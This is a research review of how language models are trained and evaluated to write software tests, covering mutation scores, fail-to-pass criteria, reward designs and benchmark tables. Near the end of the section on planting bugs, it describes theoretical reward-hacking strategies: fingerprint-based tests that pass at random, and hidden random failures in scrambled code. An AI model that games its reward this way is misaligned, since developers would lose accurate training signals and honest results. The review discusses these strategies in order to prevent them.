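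No tester learned from these mutants, but *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar contest without training, in which one model writes mutants that the current suite misses and another adds tests to catch them. The tests found 54% of 50 real Java bugs. They found 46% when a rule-based tool called MAJOR supplied the mutants, and 34% when the tester was told only which lines had not yet been executed. The difference between model-written and rule-based mutants is just four bugs, which is weak evidence that model-written mutants work better. The advantage of mutants over coverage is more convincing. About 3.45% of the model's mutants were equivalent, compared with 2.1% reported for MAJOR.

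Training on planted faults can also help with real ones. *Ockhamareto* evaluates models on faulty human submissions to programming contests. The untrained model caught 11.6% of them, the re-implemented MIST-RL 32.4% and the full method 44.6%. Much of the improvement over the untrained model probably comes from writing fewer wrong tests, because the share of tests that the reference solution passes rose from 13.8% to over 60%. This cannot explain the full method's lead over MIST-RL, because MIST-RL's tests were correct slightly more often.

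### Does a higher score mean more real bugs found?

*Ockhamareto* relies on a 2014 study by Just and colleagues that linked mutation scores to the detection of real bugs. Papadakis and colleagues later found that the link largely disappeared when they compared suites of equal size. A bigger suite catches more mutants and more real bugs because it has more tests.

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the comparison with over 100,000 tests written by 11 language models, some of which they ran both with and without reasoning. The models wrote tests for the repaired versions of 318 Java methods that had once contained real bugs. A test counted as finding the bug if the repaired version passed it and the buggy version failed it.

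Models with higher mutation scores also found more bugs. The correlation was 0.863 (1 would be perfect), and it fell to between 0.695 and 0.833 when the number of tests was fixed. This result is based on only 13 points, one for each model setting. Branch coverage correlated with bugs found almost as strongly, at 0.861, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer mutation score over branch coverage for ranking models.

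The correlation was weak within the output of a single model, which is worrying for training because GRPO compares suites by one model. But Zhao and colleagues drew random sets of 100 methods and asked whether sets with higher average mutation scores also had more bugs found, whereas GRPO compares several suites for the same program. Some programs have mutants that are easy to catch and a real bug that is hard to find, which would weaken the correlation between sets without affecting the choice among suites for one program. Settling the question would require sampling many suites for each buggy program and checking whether those with higher mutation scores are more likely to expose the bug.

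### When the original program is wrong

A mutation score relies on the original program being correct. If C were the original, MIST-RL would penalise the correct test T4. A test that expects an error for [7] would pass on C and catch the mutant that returns the last value instead of the second-to-last, because that mutant returns 7. The better a suite detects changes to C's behaviour, the higher its score, even where that behaviour is a bug.

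Zhao and colleagues found a test of this kind in a widely used Java library. One method should treat two pieces of text as equal if their contents match, but the buggy version returned false when Java stored them as different types. A model wrote a test requiring false when it saw the buggy code, and a test requiring true when it saw the repaired code. Zhao and colleagues consider mutation scores meaningless when the aim is to find a bug already in the code, because the calculation first discards every test that the code fails, which here would include the test requiring true.

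The risk remains even when testers train on correct programs. In MIST-RL and *Ockhamareto*, the tester sees the solution while writing tests. Because that solution is supposed to be correct during training, the tester may learn to take expected outputs from the code instead of the task. In MIST-RL's best-of-N experiment, the tester wrote suites for several candidate programs, some of them faulty, and the candidate that passed the most suites won. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this method works only if wrong programs fail in different ways.

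## In a real repository, does a test that fails before a repair and passes after it catch the right bug?

A repository holds all the code of a software project, often thousands of files. People usually learn of its bugs from issue reports, in which users describe problems in ordinary language. To write a test from such a report, a tester has to find the relevant code, recreate the conditions that trigger the bug and follow the project's test conventions.

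Real projects rarely come with a separate reference solution, but once developers have repaired a bug, the old version of the code can serve as the faulty program and the repaired version as the reference. A test is fail-to-pass if it fails on the old version and passes on the repaired one. ATGEN's attack reward uses the same condition.

In the running example, suppose C is the old version and A is the repaired version. T4 is fail-to-pass, because C crashes on [7] and A returns None. The wrong test T3 fails on both versions. Any test that imports a missing module or opens a file at the wrong path also fails on both, whatever the issue report describes. If the reward depended only on failing on the old version, a test that failed because of a typo would get the same reward as T4.

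### How often do agents meet the criterion?

In *Multi-SWT-Bench*, Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026) gave 340 issue reports from projects in eight programming languages to coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files. The agents received prompts but no training for the task. An agent succeeded if it wrote at least one fail-to-pass test and no test failed on the repaired version. The table shows the best result for each of the four agents, in percent.

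| Agent and model | Some test fails on the old version | Some test is fail-to-pass | Success | Success, Python | Success, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 89.1 | 79.4 | 65.3 | 82.5 | 52.5 |
| MOpenHands, Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.3 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 67.5 | 42.5 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 84.1 | 69.1 | 56.5 | 67.5 | 45.0 |
| MSWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.6 | 46.8 | 40.0 | 47.5 | 25.0 |

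Even the best agent succeeded far less often than it produced a failure on the old version. In about 14% of its tasks, it wrote a fail-to-pass test but another test failed on the repaired version. All 12 tested combinations of agent and model did better on Python than they did overall, so results from Python alone overstate success. Each language has only 40 or 45 tasks, so one task changes a language's score by more than two points. *ReProAgent* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 70.3% with the smaller model GPT-5-mini on SWT-bench Verified, a different, Python-only benchmark.

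Some of the failures have little to do with understanding the bug. For the web framework Express, an agent wrote a test that reproduced the problem, then broke the test while editing it to satisfy the project's style rules. For Catch2, a C++ testing library, an agent wrote four tests that all passed on the repaired version. The attempt still counted as a failure because the new tests changed the combined output of many tests, which an existing Catch2 test compares with a saved copy.

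Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, sorted 435 failed tests by cause. The tests came from two prompted tools, AssertFlip and OpenHands, each running on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini.

| Cause | Failed tests |
|---|---|
| **Mechanical failure** | **258** |
| Error in the test environment | 120 |
| Wrong use of a library | 101 |
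| Output in a different format from the one expected | 26 |
| No test written | 7 |
| Wrong file path | 4 |
| **Faulty implementation of the test** | **158** |
| Steps that do not trigger the bug | 65 |
| Wrong assertion | 58 |
| Wrong input or stand-in object | 35 |
| **Misunderstood requirement** | **19** |

Mechanical failures make up 59% of all failures, but 81 of the 120 environment errors came from OpenHands with the older GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-5-mini, 121 of 227 failures (53%) were mechanical. The category also includes mistakes that are not purely mechanical. For example, one test counted as wrong use of a library because the model did not realise that a method could return None, but this might equally count as misunderstanding what the code should do. The count of 19 misunderstood requirements may therefore be too low.

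### Lax and misaligned tests

The taxonomy covers only tests that missed the criterion. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) describes an experiment on whether the tests that meet it are any good at guiding a repair. Suppose a coder repairs C by returning the largest value when there is no second-largest. Call this wrong repair G. It returns 7 for [7], where the specification requires None. Two new tests treat G differently from T4:

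- T7 requires only that the function does not crash on [7]. C fails it and A passes, so it is fail-to-pass, but G passes too. A fail-to-pass test that admits many wrong repairs is lax.
- T8 expects 7 for [7]. G passes it, but the correct repair A fails. A test that rejects the developers' own repair is misaligned.

T4 is rigorous, since it accepts A and rejects G.

To measure laxity, the researchers had a language model alter the developers' repair in 280 ways per issue. Some alterations hid the symptom, for example by swallowing an error, and others repaired only part of the bug or treated the test's input as a special case. The laxity rate is the share of altered repairs that pass the generated test but fail the developers' test. The researchers prompted the model for alterations on which the two tests would disagree, so the rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary wrong repairs would pass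 a generated test.

The researchers then gave a repair agent, OpenHands with GPT-5-mini, tests generated by four tools and compared its success on the same issue with and without each test. They split the fail-to-pass tests at the median laxity rate of 20.2%, so the first two groups are equal in size.

| Kind of test | Tests | Correct repairs without the test | Correct repairs with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
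| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

Only the rigorous tests helped. The misaligned group contains every test that was not fail-to-pass, so it may include some that never failed on the old version. The harm from these tests is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by tool implies a drop of about 5.5 points instead of 3.6, and one of the four tools shows a slight gain.

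The finding that lax tests are useless depends partly on the cutoff between lax and rigorous. With a cutoff of 5% instead of 20.2%, the lax group was larger, and its tests raised the success rate by 2.5 points. But rigorous tests helped more at every cutoff the researchers tried, by between 5.6 and 8.5 points.

### When the same agent writes the test and the repair

An agent repairing a bug often writes a test before or alongside the repair, and stops when the repair passes that test. In the same study, OpenHands wrote both a test and a repair for 433 issues. The repair was wrong for 166 issues, and the test was not fail-to-pass for 120. If these errors were independent, both would occur in 10.6% of issues. Both occurred in 86 issues (19.9%), 1.87 times as often.

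The researchers conclude that the test and the repair share a misreading of the issue. Difficult issues would also produce some of this overlap, even with two separate agents, because they make both tasks harder. The study doesn't separate the two explanations. In the other 80 cases with a wrong repair, the test was fail-to-pass but too lax to catch the mistake, and the agent stopped after its repair passed.

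The researchers propose a procedure called CoHarden to prevent both problems. The agent first writes a test without touching the source code, so that no repair can influence the test. It then writes a repair and revises the test. A language model alters the current repair in up to 12 ways, and each altered version is run on the new test and the previous one. If more than 20% pass the new test but fail the previous one, the new test counts as too lax, and the agent returns to its first test and tries again, with those versions as feedback. The loop ends when the agent has changed the test without making it too lax, or after five rounds.

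| Procedure | Correct repairs | Fail-to-pass tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test and repair written together | 61.4% | 72.7% |
| Test first, no hardening | 61.0% | 82.6% |
| Hardening, but no separate first test | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Full CoHarden | 69.4% | 78.9% |

Adding hardening to the test-first procedure lowered the share of fail-to-pass tests by 3.7 points but raised the share of correct repairs by 8.4 points. A reward based only on fail-to-pass would have favoured the procedure with fewer correct repairs. Extra rounds do not explain the gain, since five rounds of general requests to review and improve reached only 63.8% correct repairs. However, CoHarden's feedback also includes instructions to look for a deeper cause and for similar code elsewhere, so the tests may explain only part of the gain. Comparing a test with the previous one also can't show that the first test was wrong.

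### Fail-to-pass as a training reward

The results described so far come from prompted agents, but Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, trained a tester, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B. Its reward is based on fail-to-pass, plus a check that the test is not too lax. The tester reads the issue report and the old version of the code, and has up to five attempts to submit a test that fails cleanly. A failure is clean if the test ran properly and failed because of the code's behaviour, not because of a missing dependency or a fault in the test environment.

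During training, a computer runs the test on the developers' repair and on up to eight other repairs, which the benchmark's official tests have already labelled correct or wrong. The balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: correct repairs that pass and wrong repairs that fail. The reward is then

`no valid submission: −0.2`

`not fail-to-pass: 0`

`fail-to-pass, balanced accuracy below 0.8: 0.2`

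`fail-to-pass, balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just below 1: 0.5`

`fail-to-pass, balanced accuracy of 1: 1`

The table applies this to the running example, with the correct program E and the wrong repair G as the other repairs.

| Test | C (old) | A (repaired) | E (correct) | G (wrong) | Fail-to-pass alone | ExecCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T4: [7] gives None | fail | pass | pass | fail | 1 | 1 |
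| T7: [7] does not crash | fail | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 0.2 |
| T5: [] gives None (illegal) | fail | pass | fail | fail | 1 | 0.2 |
| T8: [7] gives 7 | fail | fail | fail | pass | 0 | 0 |

The extra repairs separate T4 from the lax T7. They also act as extra references, which lowers the reward for the illegal test T5. T5 and T7 still earn some reward, but they have little effect on the update because Tao and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight earns 0.2 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is 0.175, compared with 0.875 for a lone answer that earns 1. In HarnessLLM, a lone partial success had the same advantage as a lone full success.

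The untrained model wrote a fail-to-pass test for 22.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a Python benchmark. Imitating 5,000 examples from a stronger model raised this to 39.6%, and 200 steps of reinforcement learning raised it to 62.2%. Doubling the number of examples brought no further gain. The gain from reinforcement learning depended heavily on the starting point. When the model had first imitated a different model, whose examples did not include its reasoning, reinforcement learning raised the rate only from 35.4% to 36.2%. The skill carried over unevenly to other languages, with a success rate of 66.7% on Rust but 2.4% on Java.

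The trained tester's tests helped an untrained repair agent solve more issues. The agent solved 64.1% with them, compared with 61.2% without generated tests and 57.3% with the untrained tester's tests. The system could not check tests against the developers' repair in this experiment, just as it couldn't in ordinary use, so any test that failed cleanly on the old version could guide the agent, even a misaligned one. No ablation included a tester trained on fail-to-pass alone, so it is unclear how much the check for laxity contributed.

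### Planting bugs in a repository

The supply of issue reports with known repairs is limited. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoid needing them by having one model plant bugs in working repositories and then repair those bugs. The original code is the reference, as in mutation testing. The model selects existing tests rather than writing new ones to reveal the bug. It plants a bug that makes some of these tests fail, then removes or weakens tests to hide it. When it repairs the bug, the model is given the removed test code as a description of what the repair must achieve.

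A planted bug has to pass seven checks:

1. The listed test files exist in the original repository and include every test file that the model weakened.
2. The model's parser, a script that reads the test output, reliably reports which tests passed and failed.
3. Enough tests pass on the original code.
4. The bug changes at least a minimum number of code files.
5. At least a minimum number of passing tests fail once the bug is in place.
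6. Some of those failures disappear when the tests are weakened.
7. Restoring any one changed file makes at least one failing test pass.

The last check removes changes unrelated to the failures. It would also reject a bug in which two files must be restored together before any test passes. *SWE-growth* (2026), a later method, also requires a designated set of other tests to keep passing, so a bug that breaks the whole project does not qualify.

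If *s* is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the reward for planting a bug is

`a check fails: −1`

`s = 0 or s = 1: −0.8`

`otherwise: 1 − 1.8s`

The reward for a bug is 0.775 if the model repairs it in one of eight attempts and −0.575 if it succeeds in seven. The reward for a repair is 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

This training raised the share of issues repaired by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, more than training on human-written issues and tests did. The elaborate reward for difficulty contributed little, since a reward of 1 for passing the checks and −1 for failing them worked almost as well. The instructions mattered more. When Wei and colleagues asked only for bugs, the model ended up making trivial one-line changes, and it learned to repair code less well than when they asked it to remove substantial pieces of code.

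Wei and colleagues also describe how a model could exploit the difficulty reward. If it could write its own tests, it could write one that always passes on the original code and passes at random about 20% of the time on any other code, which is close to the success rate with the highest reward. The test would identify the original code by a stored fingerprint. Such a test can be fail-to-pass although it checks nothing about the program's behaviour, and the model would learn nothing from trying to satisfy it. Even with fixed tests, the model could put the random failure in the program and scramble the code so that nobody could find it. Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical. They recommend basing the bugs on varied real code and not training the bug-planting role so far that it discovers such strategies.

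## Are the trained testers better by measures the reward did not use?

Training on a reward should raise that reward, so a higher score on it is weak evidence that the tests have become more useful. Results on tasks the reward did not measure, such as picking a correct program out of a batch, are more convincing. The table lists the measures researchers report, starting with those closest to the reward.

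| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Output accuracy and attack rate | A test's results on the reference solution and one faulty program |
| Mutation score | A suite's results on the reference and on slightly altered copies |
| Rank correlation | The order of many programs under generated tests and under ground-truth tests |
| Best-of-N selection | The program that the generated tests favour and the verdict of the ground-truth tests |
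| Success of a coder or repair agent | Programs written with and without the help of the tests |

### Scores close to the reward

Li and colleagues evaluated ATGEN on 911 pairs of a task and a faulty program. Unlike Prasad and colleagues, they count a test in the attack rate only if its expected output is also right. The last column is the attack rate divided by the output accuracy.

| Tester | Output is right | Attack rate | Share of right tests that expose the fault |
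|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 26.56% | 14.37% | 54% |
| UTGen, 7B | 31.83% | 16.24% | 51% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.16% | 23.38% | 57% |
| ATGEN, 7B | 74.42% | 36.99% | 50% |

ATGEN's attack rate is more than twice UTGen's because ATGEN predicts far more outputs correctly. Its correct tests are no more likely than UTGen's to expose the fault. This comparison may slightly understate ATGEN's ability to expose faults, because a weaker tester probably gets outputs right mainly on easy tasks, where faults may also be easier to expose. Among the hardest third of programs for the untrained model to break, 31% of ATGEN's correct tests exposed the fault, compared with 25% of UTGen's.

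Wang and colleagues measured Code-A1's mutation scores, which the reward did not include, on a tenth of the benchmark UnLeakedTestBench. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter tester's accuracy from 28.73% to 37.15%, but its mutation score only from 51.25% to 53.14%. At all three model sizes, the self-play baseline, whose tester never sees the code, had a higher mutation score and lower accuracy than Code-A1. In both ATGEN and the 7-billion-parameter Code-A1 model, reinforcement learning improved how well the tester predicts outputs more than how well it chooses inputs.

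### Picking one program out of 32

Lee and colleagues tested UTRL on 945 contest problems from the evaluation part of the TACO dataset. For each problem, a model not involved in the training wrote 32 programs. The researchers used the tester's tests to choose one program (best-of-N selection), then judged it with the ground-truth tests. The selection does not use a reference solution, so a tester can lose points for wrong tests or illegal inputs even if its reward would not have penalized them.

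| Tests used to choose | Qwen3-8B's programs | Qwen3-14B's programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to imitate the dataset's tests | 11.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, UTRL | 14.9% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, UTRL | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| Ground-truth tests | 20.3% | 24.2% |

(The first row follows from the gains that the paper prints beside each total. The gains in the ground-truth row do not match the totals, so the totals are the safer figures.)

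The last row shows the highest score any tester could reach, because the same tests choose the program and judge it. Selection succeeds there whenever at least one of the 32 programs passes all the tests. For about 80% of the problems, none of Qwen3-8B's programs passed, so no tester could have helped. On the other 20% or so, UTRL's 4-billion-parameter tester picked a correct program 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4.1, 48% for the untrained tester and 39% for a random choice.

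UTRL beats the untrained tester by a substantial 5.1 points, or about 48 problems, but it beats GPT-4.1 by only about 15 problems. Using a tester with 14 billion parameters instead of 4 billion added almost nothing.

### Ranking all the programs

Best-of-N selection needs only one test that separates the correct programs from the rest. Lee and colleagues also measured how well a suite ranks every program. They ranked the programs by the share of generated tests each passed and by the share of ground-truth tests each passed, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

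Suppose the candidates are A to E and the ground-truth tests are T1, T2, T4 and T6. T4 alone always selects a correct program, but B, C and D all fail it, so they tie and its correlation is 0.89. The suite of T1, T2 and T4 also selects a correct program, and its correlation is 0.97 because it places C above B and D.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, imitating the dataset's tests clearly improved selection but hardly changed the rank correlation. Imitating tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the reasoning written out, raised the correlation to 0.604, but selection was worse than with the dataset's tests.

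UTRL did well on both, though how well is a little uncertain. The paper's March 2026 revision gives correlations of 0.794 for the 4-billion-parameter tester and 0.827 for the 14-billion-parameter one, but another passage in it still gives 0.741 for the smaller tester. The revision reports a lead over GPT-4.1 only for the larger tester. In an earlier version, the smaller tester led GPT-4.1 by just 0.741 to 0.732, so those two are probably about equal on this measure.

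Lee and colleagues compared UTRL more closely with CURE, which learns from ground-truth tests instead of a reference solution, by training the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same roughly 4,500 problems. When the tests were used to choose among 32 programs written by Qwen3-8B, they picked a correct one on 14.1% of the problems with UTRL and 9.7% with CURE. With Qwen3-14B's programs, the figures were 15.9% and 12.7%. These results favour UTRL as a whole, but the methods still differ in several ways, and the comparison does not show which difference matters.

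### Generated tests or a reward model?

A developer can also use a reward model, a network that scores answers without running them, to choose between programs. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches for TCS, using InternLM2-7B-reward as the reward model. They sampled 16 programs per problem on TACO and 32 on LiveCodeBench. The test-writing model wrote one test for each program, and every program ran on all the tests. The table gives success rates in percent.

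| Model | TACO, no selection | Reward model | Own tests | LiveCodeBench, no selection | Reward model | Own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 5.63 | 12.70 | 5.78 | 14.38 | 23.30 | 22.00 |
| 1.5B, TCS | 12.31 | 15.66 | 20.52 | 20.63 | 24.01 | 27.47 |
| 7B, untrained | 14.36 | 24.87 | 18.67 | 28.56 | 42.65 | 43.01 |
| 7B, TCS | 24.09 | 31.11 | 35.35 | 37.03 | 43.01 | 48.79 |

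Before training, selecting with the reward model gave better results than selecting with the generated tests in three of the four comparisons, but after training, the tests gave better results in all four. The tests helped most on difficult problems. On those that TACO labels "hard", selecting with the tests raised the trained 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 10.56% to 25.31%.

TCS trains the coder as well as the tester, so the final success rates combine two improvements. On LiveCodeBench, the gain from selection shrank after training, from 14.45 to 11.76 points for the larger model. A better coder may leave fewer problems on which selection can help. Comparing the tests with the reward model avoids part of this difficulty, because both select from the same programs. The tests' lead over the reward model on LiveCodeBench grew from 0.36 to 5.78 points, though some of that growth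 could come from the reward model ranking the trained coder's programs less reliably.

Two other experiments show the tester's effect more clearly. In the first, Xu and colleagues used CodeRM-8B, a tester trained by imitation, to choose from the TCS coder's programs on TACO. The programs it chose solved 23.67% of the problems, slightly fewer than with no selection, while those chosen using TCS's own tests solved 35.35%. The two testers have different base models, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. In the second experiment, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model only to write programs evidently did little for its tests. Selecting with those tests raised the success rate on TACO by 0.76 points, compared with 7.50 points for a model of the same size trained only to write tests.

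A few human-written tests can be more useful for selection than many generated ones. LiveCodeBench supplies an average of 2.64 public tests per problem. For the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, selection succeeded 43.01% of the time with 32 generated tests, 45.99% with the public tests and 46.15% with both. After TCS training, it succeeded 54.75% of the time with public and generated tests together, compared with 53.40% with public tests and the reward model. The trained tester's advantage is therefore much smaller when good public tests are available.

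### How many tests does selection need?

Xu and colleagues' bound on the probability of choosing a wrong program from *N* candidates with *K* tests is

`(N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)`

As before, *α* is the rate of tests that the reference fails, and *δ* is the rate of reference-passing tests that catch the hardest wrong candidate.

The proof starts with one correct and one wrong candidate. Each test changes the correct candidate's lead by +1, 0 or −1. The lead grows with probability at least *δ* and shrinks with probability at most *α*, so it grows by at least *δ* − *α* per test on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the correct candidate is not ahead after *K* independent tests is at most the exponential term. There are at most *N* − 1 wrong candidates, and adding up this probability for each of them gives the bound.

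With 16 candidates and a margin *δ* − *α* of 0.2, the bound is 10.9 for 16 tests, which is uninformative because a probability is never more than 1. It first drops below 1 at 136 tests and reaches about 0.09 at 256.

The simple bound is loose partly because it treats every wrong candidate as if it were the hardest to catch. Xu and colleagues also give a sharper bound with a separate term for each wrong candidate. Suppose one of 15 wrong candidates has a margin of 0.2 and the other 14 have margins of 0.5. With 64 tests, the simple bound is 4.2 and the sharper one is 0.28.

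ATGEN's scores give a rough idea of realistic margins. About 26% of its tests are wrong and 37% catch their target, so the margin is about 0.11. For UTGen, 68% of tests are wrong and 16% catch their target, so the margin is negative and the theorem gives no guarantee. Such tests can still be useful if most of the wrong ones, like T3, fail every candidate.

This theorem, like CURE's, assumes that tests are independent, but a tester may produce repetitive tests. In Li and colleagues' selection experiment on APPS, a set of programming problems, ten ATGEN tests led to a correct program 35.00% of the time, compared with 30.67% for UTGen and 38.33% for human-written tests. Using more than ten ATGEN tests brought no further gain, which Li and colleagues attribute to a reward for finding one revealing test. Using four tests per candidate gave Xu and colleagues a small gain on LiveCodeBench and an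 even smaller one on TACO, where the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 35.35% to 36.43%.

### Training and repairing programs with the tests

Wang and colleagues repeated their fixed-test training of the 1.5-billion-parameter coder, using tests from other sources. The table gives the coder's average score on the same three benchmarks.

| Source of the tests | Coder's score |
|---|---|
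| No training | 51.21 |
| Untrained tester | 55.40 |
| Tester trained by imitation | 56.22 |
| The KodCode dataset | 56.23 |
| Code-A1's tester | 56.75 |

Code-A1's tests did best, but even the untrained tester's tests produced about three quarters of the improvement, so the coder's score does not depend much on the quality of the tests. Code-A1's half-point lead over the dataset's tests could easily come from chance differences between training runs.

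Training the tester also had little effect on best-of-N selection with the 3-billion-parameter models. It raised the tester's combined score for accuracy and mutants caught from 8.91 to 15.29. But when the tester chose from 16 programs by the untrained coder, the average success rate rose only from 65.13% to 65.82%. On HumanEval+, the difference was one problem out of 164. The tester had trained with the code in view but could not see the programs here, which may have reduced its advantage.

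Test quality mattered more when an agent used the tests to repair real repositories. Tao and colleagues gave ExecCritic's tests to the untrained repair agent described earlier and to one trained to repair code using test feedback. The table compares the two agents on SWE-bench Verified and adds results with stronger tests.

| Source of the tests | Fail-to-pass tests | Issues solved, untrained agent | Issues solved, trained agent |
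|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained tester | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| ExecCritic's tester | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official fail-to-pass tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Training the tester turned a loss of nearly four points into a gain for both agents. This is good evidence that the tests became more useful, because the tester's reward did not measure whether anyone used its tests to repair an issue. The repair rates are averages over three runs, but every run used the same set of tests. Part of the gain over the first row may come from extra computation, since an agent with a test gets up to five more attempts at the repair.

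Fail-to-pass tests can still accept incorrect repairs, and a higher fail-to-pass rate did not bring a proportional gain in solved issues. GPT-5.6-sol wrote fail-to-pass tests far more often than ExecCritic's tester, but the solve rate with its tests was only about one point higher. With the official tests, it was about four points higher still.

GPT-5.6's results on a harder benchmark are consistent with this. With its own tests, GPT-5.6 solved 85.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 81.5% without them. On SWE-Bench Pro, its tests raised the rate only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the official tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that Pro requires broader tests, since its issues average 14.43 official fail-to-pass tests, compared with 3.03 for Verified. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

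### Small models, old rivals and imperfect ground truth

As in the ablations, most of these testers are small and most of the problems are short. All the testers except ExecCritic's have at most 14 billion parameters. Contest problems have precise specifications and many existing solutions, which makes expected outputs easier to predict and check than in ordinary software.

The comparison models are also out of date, so a small trained tester that beats GPT-4-turbo or GPT-4.1 may not beat a current model. ExecCritic's tester did about as well as Codex-5.3, which wrote fail-to-pass tests for 61.0% of the issues, but much worse than GPT-5.6-sol. OpenAI has since released stronger models. Researchers could apply the same training to a larger model, but the gain might be smaller if that model already writes good tests.

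Finally, the ground-truth tests can miss faults. Suppose they are T1, T2 and T4, and the candidates are A to F. The faulty program F passes all three. A generated suite identical to the ground truth has a rank correlation of 1. Adding T6, which exposes F, makes the suite better but lowers its correlation to 0.89. If T6 changes the choice from F to A in best-of-N selection, the score does not improve, because both programs pass the ground-truth tests.
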